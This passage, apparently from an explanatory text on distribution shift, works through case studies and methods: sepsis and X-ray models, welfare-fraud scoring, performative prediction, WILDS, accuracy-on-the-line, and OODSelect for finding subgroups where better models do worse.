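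To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%. When prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and was 0.641 on the Indiana images. The rise is too large to be sampling noise. The fall is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals for its two AUCs overlap.

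The hospitals' different prevalences suggest label shift. Their scanners also differ, so the same disease can look different at each hospital. There was concept shift too, because Mount Sinai's labels counted a scan as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues lacked the patient details needed to determine how much each difference contributed.

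Labels may also cover only some people. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes a model the city built to select welfare applications for investigation. The model was trained on past investigations, so it had no labels for people caseworkers had never investigated. In early tests it wrongly flagged applicants who were not Dutch nationals more often than others, and the developers reweighted the training data to shrink that gap. In a live pilot in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it. Concept shift is a plausible cause, since caseworkers may act on suspicions that aren't recorded in any database. But the pilot was small, and its results alone can't show whether the cause was a shift, chance or a side effect of the reweighting.

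### New places and equipment

Inputs can also differ between departments of the same hospital. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of portable scans, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so even a model built for one hospital could learn to predict pneumonia from differences between scanners instead of from the lungs. Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted colours only when they inspected the images manually.

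Poor conditions in clinics can also lead a model to reject images. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in Thailand that used a Google model to detect eye damage from diabetes (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020). Nurses photographed each patient's retina, and the model either graded the photograph or rejected it as too poor to grade. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, and bright light shrinks the pupils, which makes the photographs worse. Staff had to refer patients with rejected images to a specialist, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong.

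This is mainly a covariate shift in image quality. Rejecting poor images protects accuracy on the rest, but the rejected images get no answer. If a model rejects 21% of images and is right on 95% of those it accepts, it gives a correct answer for only 75% of all images. Beede and colleagues studied how the clinics worked and did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether accuracy also fell on the accepted images.

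### A new place and a different label

The most heavily studied case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, developed the first version on data from three health care organisations, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, which had not supplied any of the development data. The model had an AUC of 0.63. It sent alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

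Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that the two sides had defined sepsis differently, so new patients may not explain the whole difference between their results. Epic had identified cases by billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, though he considered its definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Epic disputed the Michigan results, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

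The timing of the scores matters because the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score goes up, and the model appears to have predicted what the doctor already suspected. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Earlier scores are also based on less data, which may explain some of the fall.

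Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's is a concept shift caused by the choice of label, and another part comes from counting predictions at different moments. The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Separating these causes would require retesting the model at Epic's original hospitals with Michigan's definition of sepsis, which none of these studies did.

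Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own historical data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The old version, still running in the background, scored 0.65 to 0.84, so different patients or definitions cannot explain the improvement. Local tuning might explain some of it, but the study had no untuned copy of the new version for comparison.

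Even after tuning, hospitals needed different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a patient with a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

The choice of label alone can change a model's measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran one locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUCs were 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94, a spread nearly as wide as the one across the four health systems. Two hospitals that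 define sepsis differently could therefore report quite different AUCs for this model even if their patients did not differ.

### The passage of time

Time can produce all three kinds of shift. Winter pneumonia is an example of label shift. The paper on *dashi*, a software library for studying shifts in health data, gives changing laboratory protocols as an example of covariate shift and a new treatment that alters the course of a disease as an example of concept shift (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026).

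The COVID-19 pandemic brought several such changes within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Daily alerts were 43% higher in the three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases than in the three weeks before, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Alerts per patient rose about 2.2-fold.

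Hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which is a covariate shift. Sepsis may also have become more common. COVID-19 was a new cause of fever and fast breathing, so the chance of sepsis given those signs could have changed too. Alert counts aren't enough to tell which of these changes occurred, or whether the model became less accurate, because the extra alerts are correct if there are enough extra cases of sepsis.

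A model may hold up well in calmer periods. Dutta and colleagues trained their model on data from January to May 2023, tracked its weekly AUC from March to August 2024, and found no drift. However, their check covers less than six months and would miss any drop in AUC between the end of the training data and the first week of testing.

### Faults in the data pipeline

A model's inputs can change because the patients, the equipment or the world changes, or because the software that prepares the inputs breaks. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a person's true features $X$ from the recorded features $X^*$ that the model receives. A population change alters $P(X,Y)$, whereas a pipeline fault alters only $P(X^*\mid X)$, which describes how the system records the true features.

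One example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. One input is recent listening activity, which the software computes by joining a table of users to a table of listening events. If the user identifiers in the two tables stop matching, the join fails and the software fills in zero, so the records look as if people had stopped listening.

Suppose 10% of users are inactive, and 60% of inactive users leave, compared with 5% of active users. One month, the share of users with zero recorded activity jumps to 55%. Half of the active users may have stopped listening, or the join may have failed for a random half of all users, so their activity was recorded as zero.

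| | Users with zero recorded activity | Share of those who leave | Share of all users who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 60% | 10.5% |
| Half of active users stop listening | 55% | 60% | 35.3% |
| Join fails for half of users | 55% | 15% | 10.5% |

The model receives the same activity column in the last two rows. In the first case, its 60% estimate for inactive users is still right, and the company has a real problem with its subscribers. In the second case, the estimate is four times too high because most of the users recorded as inactive are listening as usual. The second case is a concept shift for the model, since $P(Y\mid X^*)$ has changed even though $P(Y\mid X)$ has not.

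A real change in behaviour may call for retraining, recalibration or no change to the model at all, whereas a failed join needs to be repaired. Retraining on the broken records would teach the model that zero activity means a 15% risk, which is the best estimate while the fault lasts but badly wrong once an engineer fixes it.

Leest and colleagues simulated a change in user behaviour and a failed join on a public dataset from a streaming service. Without using new labels, they tried to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged users who leave with the share of leavers whom the model flags. Importance weighting, which assumes that the population has changed, was off by 0.01 on average after the change in behaviour and by 0.16 after the failed join. A method that assumes the records have changed but the outcomes haven't was off by 0.41 after the change in behaviour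 and by 0.05 after the failed join. When both events happened together, each method did worse than assuming that the F1 score hadn't changed.

Because the researchers created the faults themselves, their results show how harmful a wrong diagnosis can be but not how often real pipelines break this way. Recording whether the join succeeded for each user is easy and lets engineers tell the two cases apart without waiting months to see who leaves.

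### Changes caused by the model itself

Predictions often lead to actions, and the actions change the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, handle this by letting the deployment distribution depend on the model. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of examples $Z=(X,Y)$ that arises once people use that model. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the distribution that it brings about:

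$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

A model $\theta_S$ is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the distribution that it causes:

$$\theta_S \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

Retraining a stable model $\theta_S$ on fresh data gives back the same model, because $\theta_S$ has the lowest risk on $\mathcal{D}(\theta_S)$, the distribution that results from deploying it. It may not have the lowest performative risk, which is a model's risk on the distribution that results from its own deployment, because retraining compares all models on the fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta_S)$.

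Take a bank that sets interest rates by predicted risk of default. It used to charge everyone the rate for a 4% risk, and 10% of one group of borrowers defaulted. Higher interest makes loans harder to repay, so suppose when the bank's model predicts a risk of $\theta$ for this group, the share who default is $0.08 + 0.5\,\theta$.

The first model learns from the old data and predicts that 10% of the group will default. The bank raises the group's interest rate, and 13% default. After the first round of retraining, on these new loans, the model predicts 13%. The bank raises the rate again, and 14.5% default. After the second round it predicts 14.5%, and 15.25% default. Further rounds bring both figures closer to 16%, where they agree and retraining changes nothing.

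An analyst who looked only at prediction errors would be pleased. The gap between predicted and actual defaults halves each time, from 3 percentage points to 1.5 and then 0.75, while the borrowers do worse each time. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has a performative risk of 0.134. A model that predicts 0% for the whole group has a risk of only 0.080, because the low interest rate keeps defaults down to 8%. Its prediction is false, and its loss is lower anyway. (Low performative risk isn't always good for borrowers, either. In other examples, a lender could reach it by making default almost certain and then predicting it.)

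The process settles here because each extra point of predicted risk adds only half a point of defaults. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the loss is strongly convex with constant $\gamma$, meaning it curves upwards at least that fast, and smooth with constant $\beta$. Suppose also that changing the parameters by one unit moves the distribution by at most $\varepsilon$. Then repeated retraining converges to a stable model if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. If people react more strongly than that, retraining may never settle.

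The bank example is a concept shift with unchanged inputs. If applicants paid off a credit card to improve their scores, the inputs would change too. Perdomo and colleagues simulated that kind of reaction on credit data, so their experiments show how retraining behaves under an assumed response, not how real borrowers respond. Refusing loans also recreates the problem of selective collection, because the bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

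The sepsis model shows how hard such effects are to measure in real use. The 2026 study of four health systems counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders and so help create the label used to judge whether the alert was correct. An alert could also prevent the label, if it leads to early treatment that prevents the organ damage the definition also requires. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the first effect may have inflated their accuracy figures. They found no significant change in how often patients met the definition after the new version arrived. This is somewhat reassuring, but the old version had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so there was no recent period without alerts for comparison.

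Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They measured an AUC of 0.89 under the same broad definition of sepsis, which is within the range from the four sites where clinicians received alerts. This makes it less likely that the alerts had a very large effect on measured accuracy, but the hospitals differ in too many other ways to rule out a moderate one.

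## Measuring how much accuracy a shift costs

In one task of the WILDS benchmark, a model that detects tumours in tissue slides is 93.2% accurate at the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% accurate at a new one. Some or all of this 22.9-point drop may occur because the new hospital's slides are harder to classify, not because of the shift. If a model trained at the new hospital also scored 70.3% there, the shift would have caused none of the drop.

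### Separating shift from difficulty

Let $a(T\to D)$ be the accuracy of a model trained on the training distribution $T$ and tested on the deployment distribution $D$. The usual comparison tests one model on both distributions, and the difference has two parts:

$$a(T\to T)-a(T\to D)=\underbrace{\big[a(T\to T)-a(D\to D)\big]}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{\big[a(D\to D)-a(T\to D)\big]}_{\text{shift}}$$

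If a model trained at the new hospital reached 85% accuracy there, 8.2 points of the 22.9-point drop would come from harder slides and 14.7 from the shift.

To isolate the second part, Koh and colleagues recommend holding the evaluation data fixed and changing only the training data. The cleanest version, test-to-test, trains a second model entirely on data from the deployment distribution. A fair comparison needs as many labelled deployment examples as the original training set contains, and none of the WILDS datasets has that many. Where possible, they use mixed-to-test, which needs fewer deployment examples. They replace some of the training examples with examples from the deployment groups, retrain, and test on the remaining deployment examples. The mixed model has to fit both distributions at once, so it may do slightly worse than a model trained only on deployment data. However, the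 comparison also checks that a single model can do well on both distributions, which is what a small $\lambda$ means in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues.

The measured effect of a shift depends on the comparison used. In one task from Koh and colleagues, a model identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments cells received from microscope images. After training on 33 batches of experiments, it is 35.9% accurate on other images from those batches and 29.9% accurate on 14 new batches, a drop of 6.0 points. When Koh and colleagues moved half of the new batches' images into the training set, keeping its size the same, accuracy on the other half was 39.8%. By this measure, the shift lowers accuracy by 9.9 points. The first comparison understated the drop mainly because the training batches contained slightly more of a cell type on which the model is less accurate.

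For other tasks they fall back on the simpler comparison, which they call train-to-train.

| WILDS task | Measure | ID comparison | ID | OOD | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, unseen hospital | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Animals, unseen cameras | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Code completion, unseen projects | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
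| Wheat heads, unseen countries | Detection accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| Treated cells, unseen batches | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |

The animal task uses photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for 182 species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Koh and colleagues randomly divided the cameras between training and testing, so the two sets should be about equally hard, and the 16-point drop is a reasonable estimate of the shift's effect.

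The tumour result is harder to interpret. Of only five hospitals, Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its images looked the most distinct. The 22.9 points therefore apply to an unusually different hospital and may include some difference in difficulty. Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points on the training hospitals and 6.4 on the new one. Koh and colleagues ask anyone who submits results on this task to report ten runs instead of the usual three.

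The WILDS benchmark is also a selected sample, because it includes only datasets that showed a large drop. Koh and colleagues tried other shifts in product reviews, such as new product categories and later years, many of which caused only modest drops. They also left out a driving dataset in which object recognition stayed accurate across locations. So WILDS is good evidence that real shifts can lower accuracy by 10 or 20 points, but it doesn't show how often they do.

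### Dividing a drop between inputs and labels

Once a developer knows how large a drop is, the next question is whether the inputs changed or the relation of label to input did. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky answer it by comparing the two distributions on inputs that are common in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of an input in training and deployment, they define a shared distribution $S$ with density proportional to

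$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

This is small wherever either density is small. Let $r_T(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ when labels follow the training relation, and $r_D(x)$ its expected loss when they follow the deployment relation. The increase in risk is then the sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_T]-\mathbb{E}_T[r_T]}_{\text{inputs: training to shared}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_D-r_T]}_{\text{label relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[r_D]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_D]}_{\text{inputs: shared to deployment}}$$

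In the earlier X-ray example, sharp images make up 80% of the training data and 40% of the deployment data, and the model errs on 5% of sharp images and 25% of blurred ones. Suppose the new hospital also defines pneumonia differently, which raises the error rates there to 10% and 30%. Overall error then rises from 9% in training to 22% at the new hospital. The formula gives a shared distribution with 64% sharp images and 36% blurred ones.

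| Inputs from | Labels from | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | 9.0% | |
| Shared | Training | 12.2% | +3.2 |
| Shared | Deployment | 17.2% | +5.0 |
| Deployment | Deployment | 22.0% | +4.8 |

Eight of the 13 points of lost accuracy come from the larger share of blurred images, and five from the new definition. Adding more blurred images to the training set might recover some of the eight points, but not the other five. Recovering those would require labels from the new hospital.

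The method needs labels from both training and deployment, and it can compare how labels relate to inputs only where the training and deployment inputs overlap. If most deployment inputs never occur in training, the method attributes most of the drop to the third term, whatever the cause. Cai and colleagues applied the method to employment prediction from census data, where it suggested ways to improve the model, and to satellite images, where it helped explain why some domain adaptation methods hadn't raised accuracy.

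In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a testbed called WhyShift from five tabular datasets. Across 86,000 model configurations, they found that changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ were the most common kind of natural shift. This is a problem for methods such as importance weighting, which assume that $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same.

### Harder images or unfamiliar ones

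Even a careful copy of a test set can be harder than the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets mentioned earlier for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). One model scored 82.9% on the original ImageNet images and 72.2% on the new ones.

They suspect that their images were slightly harder. When they filled the new ImageNet test set with only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original. A small choice in how people clean a dataset can therefore move accuracy by ten points. "Harder" here means harder for these models, though. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) note in *Accuracy on the Line* that people do about equally well on CIFAR-10 and its reproductions.

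Miller and colleagues also tried to separate the two explanations by testing models that had never trained on CIFAR-10. ImageNet includes all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they took models trained on ImageNet and restricted their predictions to those classes. Nothing in these models' training favours the original CIFAR-10 test set over the reproduction. The ImageNet models' accuracy still fell on the reproduction, but by less than that of models trained on CIFAR-10. Both explanations are therefore partly right. The new images are somewhat harder for current methods, and training on CIFAR-10 also tunes a model to peculiarities of the original images.

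Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, measured the difficulty of each test image. They trained several copies of a network on CIFAR-10 and averaged the probabilities that the copies gave to each class. An image gets a high confusion score if this average is spread over many classes. On the original test set, the mean score was 0.357 and accuracy was 83%. On two reproductions of that set, the mean scores were 0.550 and 0.538, and accuracy was 71% and 69%. On CINIC-10, a test set with the same classes but images from ImageNet, the mean score was 0.640 and accuracy was 57%. Most of the loss in accuracy came from images with high scores.

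A high score doesn't establish that an image is hard in itself, however. The networks learned only from CIFAR-10, so they will also do badly on a clear photograph of a kind that CIFAR-10 lacks. The score shows which images produce errors, but not whether difficulty or shift is the cause.

### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues found something else that matters for anyone choosing a model. The ranking of models barely changed between the old and new test sets, and a straight line predicted each model's new score from its old one. For CIFAR-10 the line was

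$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{original accuracy} - 72.7\%$$

so each extra point on the original test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one.

Miller and colleagues tested how far this pattern extends. Their experiments covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. In each test, they trained many models on the same distribution and measured each one's ID and OOD accuracy. They plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. If a shift did not reduce accuracy, the points would lie on the diagonal. In most tests, they lay close to a line below the diagonal, a pattern now called accuracy on the line.

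The axes of these plots use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where models have little room left to improve.

Which model counts as more robust depends on the scale used to measure the drop in accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 results of Recht and colleagues, an older method based on random features fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, and the best network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. The network lost far less in percentage points, 2.9 against 12.5, but on the probit scale both fell by about 0.45. The network's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's did not quite double.

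These lines often fit the data very closely. The usual measure of fit, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Trained on | Tested on | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A reproduction (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A reproduction (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 |
| Satellite images up to 2012 | Satellite images from 2016 on | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
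| Wildlife cameras, no pretraining | New cameras | 0.536 |

More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the same line. This suggests that a developer who wants good OOD accuracy should pick the model with the best ID accuracy. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues only limits how far OOD error can exceed ID error, and doesn't predict which model will do best.

Miller and colleagues give a simple case in which a line must appear. Two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta^\top\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$. The shift multiplies the centres by $\alpha$, multiplies the spread by $\gamma$, and pushes the centres a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Substituting the new values gives

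$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term is nearly zero and every classifier lies on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, for example, a classifier with 97.7% ID accuracy has 91.9% OOD accuracy, and one with 84.1% has 75.8%.

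The same calculation suggests that the line should fail when the direction of the shift is related to what the models learned. If the shift alters a feature that some models use heavily and others ignore, the last term is large and differs from model to model. The shape of the clouds matters too. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images equally in all directions, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, as their theory predicts.

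The WILDS tumour task is the clearest exception among their real datasets. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital, so a developer who saw only the ID scores could not have told them apart.

### When better models do worse

A negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy would be worse than a weak one, because picking the best ID model would then tend to pick a bad OOD model. Spurious correlations can cause this. Suppose one pneumonia model uses only the lungs and is 80% accurate everywhere, while another also uses the metal marker that identifies the hospital and is 90% accurate at the training hospitals but 70% elsewhere. Among models that rely on the marker to different degrees, higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy, but the correlation is positive among models that ignore the marker and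 differ in how well they detect pneumonia from the lungs.

The sign of the correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance depends partly on which models a researcher includes. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier studies missed negative correlations because their models were too similar. They tested a more varied set and found negative correlations in several real datasets.

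Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, found another way the same result can arise. It requires both mislabelled training data and inputs with many nuisance features, which carry no information about the label. A model that memorises wrong labels has to use these features to tell the mislabelled examples from the rest, so it can fail when the features change in deployment. More training data did not fix the problem and sometimes made it worse.

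Neither study rules out that these cases are rare, and most standard benchmarks do show a positive correlation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this correlation can be misleading, because an average over many images can hide a group on which better models do worse.

For example, suppose three models have ID accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%, and we test them on 100 OOD images of two kinds.

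| ID accuracy | Correct on 60 typical images | Correct on 40 unusual images | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 30 | 60% |
| 85% | 39 | 26 | 65% |
| 90% | 48 | 22 | 70% |

Overall, the best ID model is also the best OOD model. On the 40 unusual images it is the worst. Real test sets don't come with a label that separates the two kinds of image, so Salaudeen and colleagues wrote an algorithm, OODSelect, to search for them:

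1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training data, and record each model's ID accuracy on the probit scale.
2. Test every model on every OOD image, and record whether it was right or wrong.
3. Fix a number of images, $S$, and search for the $S$ images on which the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is lowest. There are far too many possible subsets to try them all, so the algorithm gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty if they don't add up to $S$.
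4. Measure the correlation on the selected images using models that played no part in the search.
5. Repeat for other values of $S$ to find the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation, which they set at −0.3 or below.

The most striking result comes from 1,800 models trained on four public chest X-ray datasets to detect any abnormality, then tested on 71,433 images from a fifth dataset. The correlation across models was 0.86 on the full OOD set and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, or 77% of the total. The paper's appendix gives a weaker −0.46 for a subset of that size but −0.83 for one of 50,000 images, so the finding doesn't depend on which 55,000-image figure is correct.

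Other datasets gave smaller subsets. The subset figures in the table come from the appendix. The table also includes the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models and so is less sensitive to a few extreme ones.

| OOD data | Correlation on all images | Largest negative subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
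| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife at a new camera | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

### Can an optimiser always find such a subset?

OODSelect is designed to find a negative correlation and can discard any of the 71,433 images, so it might produce one from noise alone.

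Testing on held-out models is the best way to check whether a subset of images only reflects accidents in the models used to find it. Such a subset should show no particular pattern in other models. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among its results and the last 20% to measure the correlation. On X-rays, the negative correlation was weaker but still present when the search and measurement models came from entirely different families of networks. The selected images must therefore share something that affects many kinds of model in the same way.

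Shrinking the test set doesn't cause the reversal, because random subsets of 55,000 X-rays had a correlation of 0.84. The difficulty of the images explains only a small part of the effect. The correlation was −0.40 on the 5,000 X-rays that models misclassified most often, compared with −0.98 on the 5,000 that OODSelect chose. Salaudeen and colleagues describe the correlation on the most misclassified images as close to zero, which slightly understates how negative it was.

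The controls don't help every dataset equally. For the sketches, the rank correlation is positive even on the selected subset, so a few extreme models may account for the negative figure. The same is true of the tumour slides from hospital 5, where the subset is much larger and the result looks more impressive.

The 77% of X-rays with a negative correlation may also include many on which better models do no worse. Suppose better models do worse on 10,000 images and all models do equally well on another 40,000. The correlation on the combined 50,000 is as negative as on the 10,000 alone, because images on which all models do equally well don't affect it. OODSelect looks for the largest subset that keeps the correlation negative, so it is likely to include such images.

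The pattern also doesn't prove that spurious correlations are the cause, because concept shift could produce the same negative correlation. If some borderline images were labelled differently in the fifth X-ray dataset, the models that had learned the original convention best would get those images wrong most often. The patient records don't show which explanation is right. "Pleural other", a label for certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, applied to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set. This difference is statistically significant but too small for a hospital to use to predict which patients are affected.

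Models with higher ID accuracy do worse on some X-rays, and the overall correlation between ID and OOD accuracy hides this. Salaudeen and colleagues claimed in their preprint that the positive correlation is often an artefact of averaging. In the NeurIPS version they claim only that it "can be", which fits their results better. The model with the best ID accuracy is still usually the best choice for average OOD accuracy, but a hospital that cares about a particular group of patients has to test the model on that group.

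### Models trained on web-scale data

All of these measurements need a training distribution to compare with. For a model trained on billions of images and captions from the web, nobody can say exactly what that distribution contains. CLIP, one such model from OpenAI, can do zero-shot prediction, which means classifying images into categories that a user describes in words, with no further training. If CLIP does well on ImageNet sketches, it may have learned a general idea of each object, or it may have seen thousands of similar sketches.

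Effective robustness is an attempt to measure such models fairly. It is the difference between a model's OOD accuracy and the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy, with the line fitted to models that trained only on the ID data. For ImageNet and its reproduction, the line of Recht and colleagues is

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11\times\text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

A model that scores 80% on the original test set is predicted to score 68.6% on the reproduction. If it scores 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 percentage points. A model that improves on both test sets but scores only as predicted on the reproduction has an effective robustness of zero.

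Pretraining on other data sometimes lifts a model above the line. When Miller and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10 or satellite images, accuracy rose on both test sets but the models stayed on the original line. On wildlife photographs, pretrained networks followed a different line, possibly because ImageNet shows animals from many angles, whereas each wildlife camera has a fixed view. Satellite images are all taken from directly overhead, so pretraining on other angles would not help there. On CIFAR-10, two zero-shot CLIP models lay slightly above the line. Miller and colleagues also describe concurrent work in which pretrained models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness during further training on the ID data.

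Effective robustness depends on which test set counts as ID, and for a web-trained model that choice is arbitrary. If the model's training data happened to resemble the ImageNet reproduction more than the original, the model would sit above the line and look robust for that reason alone. A high value therefore shows that a model differs from models trained on ImageNet, but not that it would stay accurate at a new hospital or with a new camera.

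OODSelect has the same difficulty. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested zero-shot vision-language models on their selected subsets, the negative correlations disappeared. The weakest correlation they report for the selected images was 0.62 on VLCS and 0.94 on chest X-rays. They warn against reading this as robustness. The zero-shot models were not trained on the four X-ray datasets as the others were, so the "ID" and "OOD" images may both be new to them. Because the datasets are public, it is also possible that both were in their training data.

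Newer models are often compared on plain OOD accuracy, which avoids having to choose an ID test set but doesn't correct for overall accuracy. *CLIMP* (2026) introduces a CLIP-style model that uses a different network design, Mamba, in place of the usual transformer. In its developers' own tests, the best version averaged 35.2% on five variants of ImageNet, 2.0 points above the best transformer trained for comparison, although that transformer did better on two of the five. On one variant, CLIMP also beat a CLIP model trained on a dataset 167 times larger, which its developers take as evidence that network design can matter more than the amount of data. The 2.0-point lead could also come from CLIMP being better at recognising objects in general, which would move it further along the line but not above it.

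## Evidence of performance gaps between groups of people

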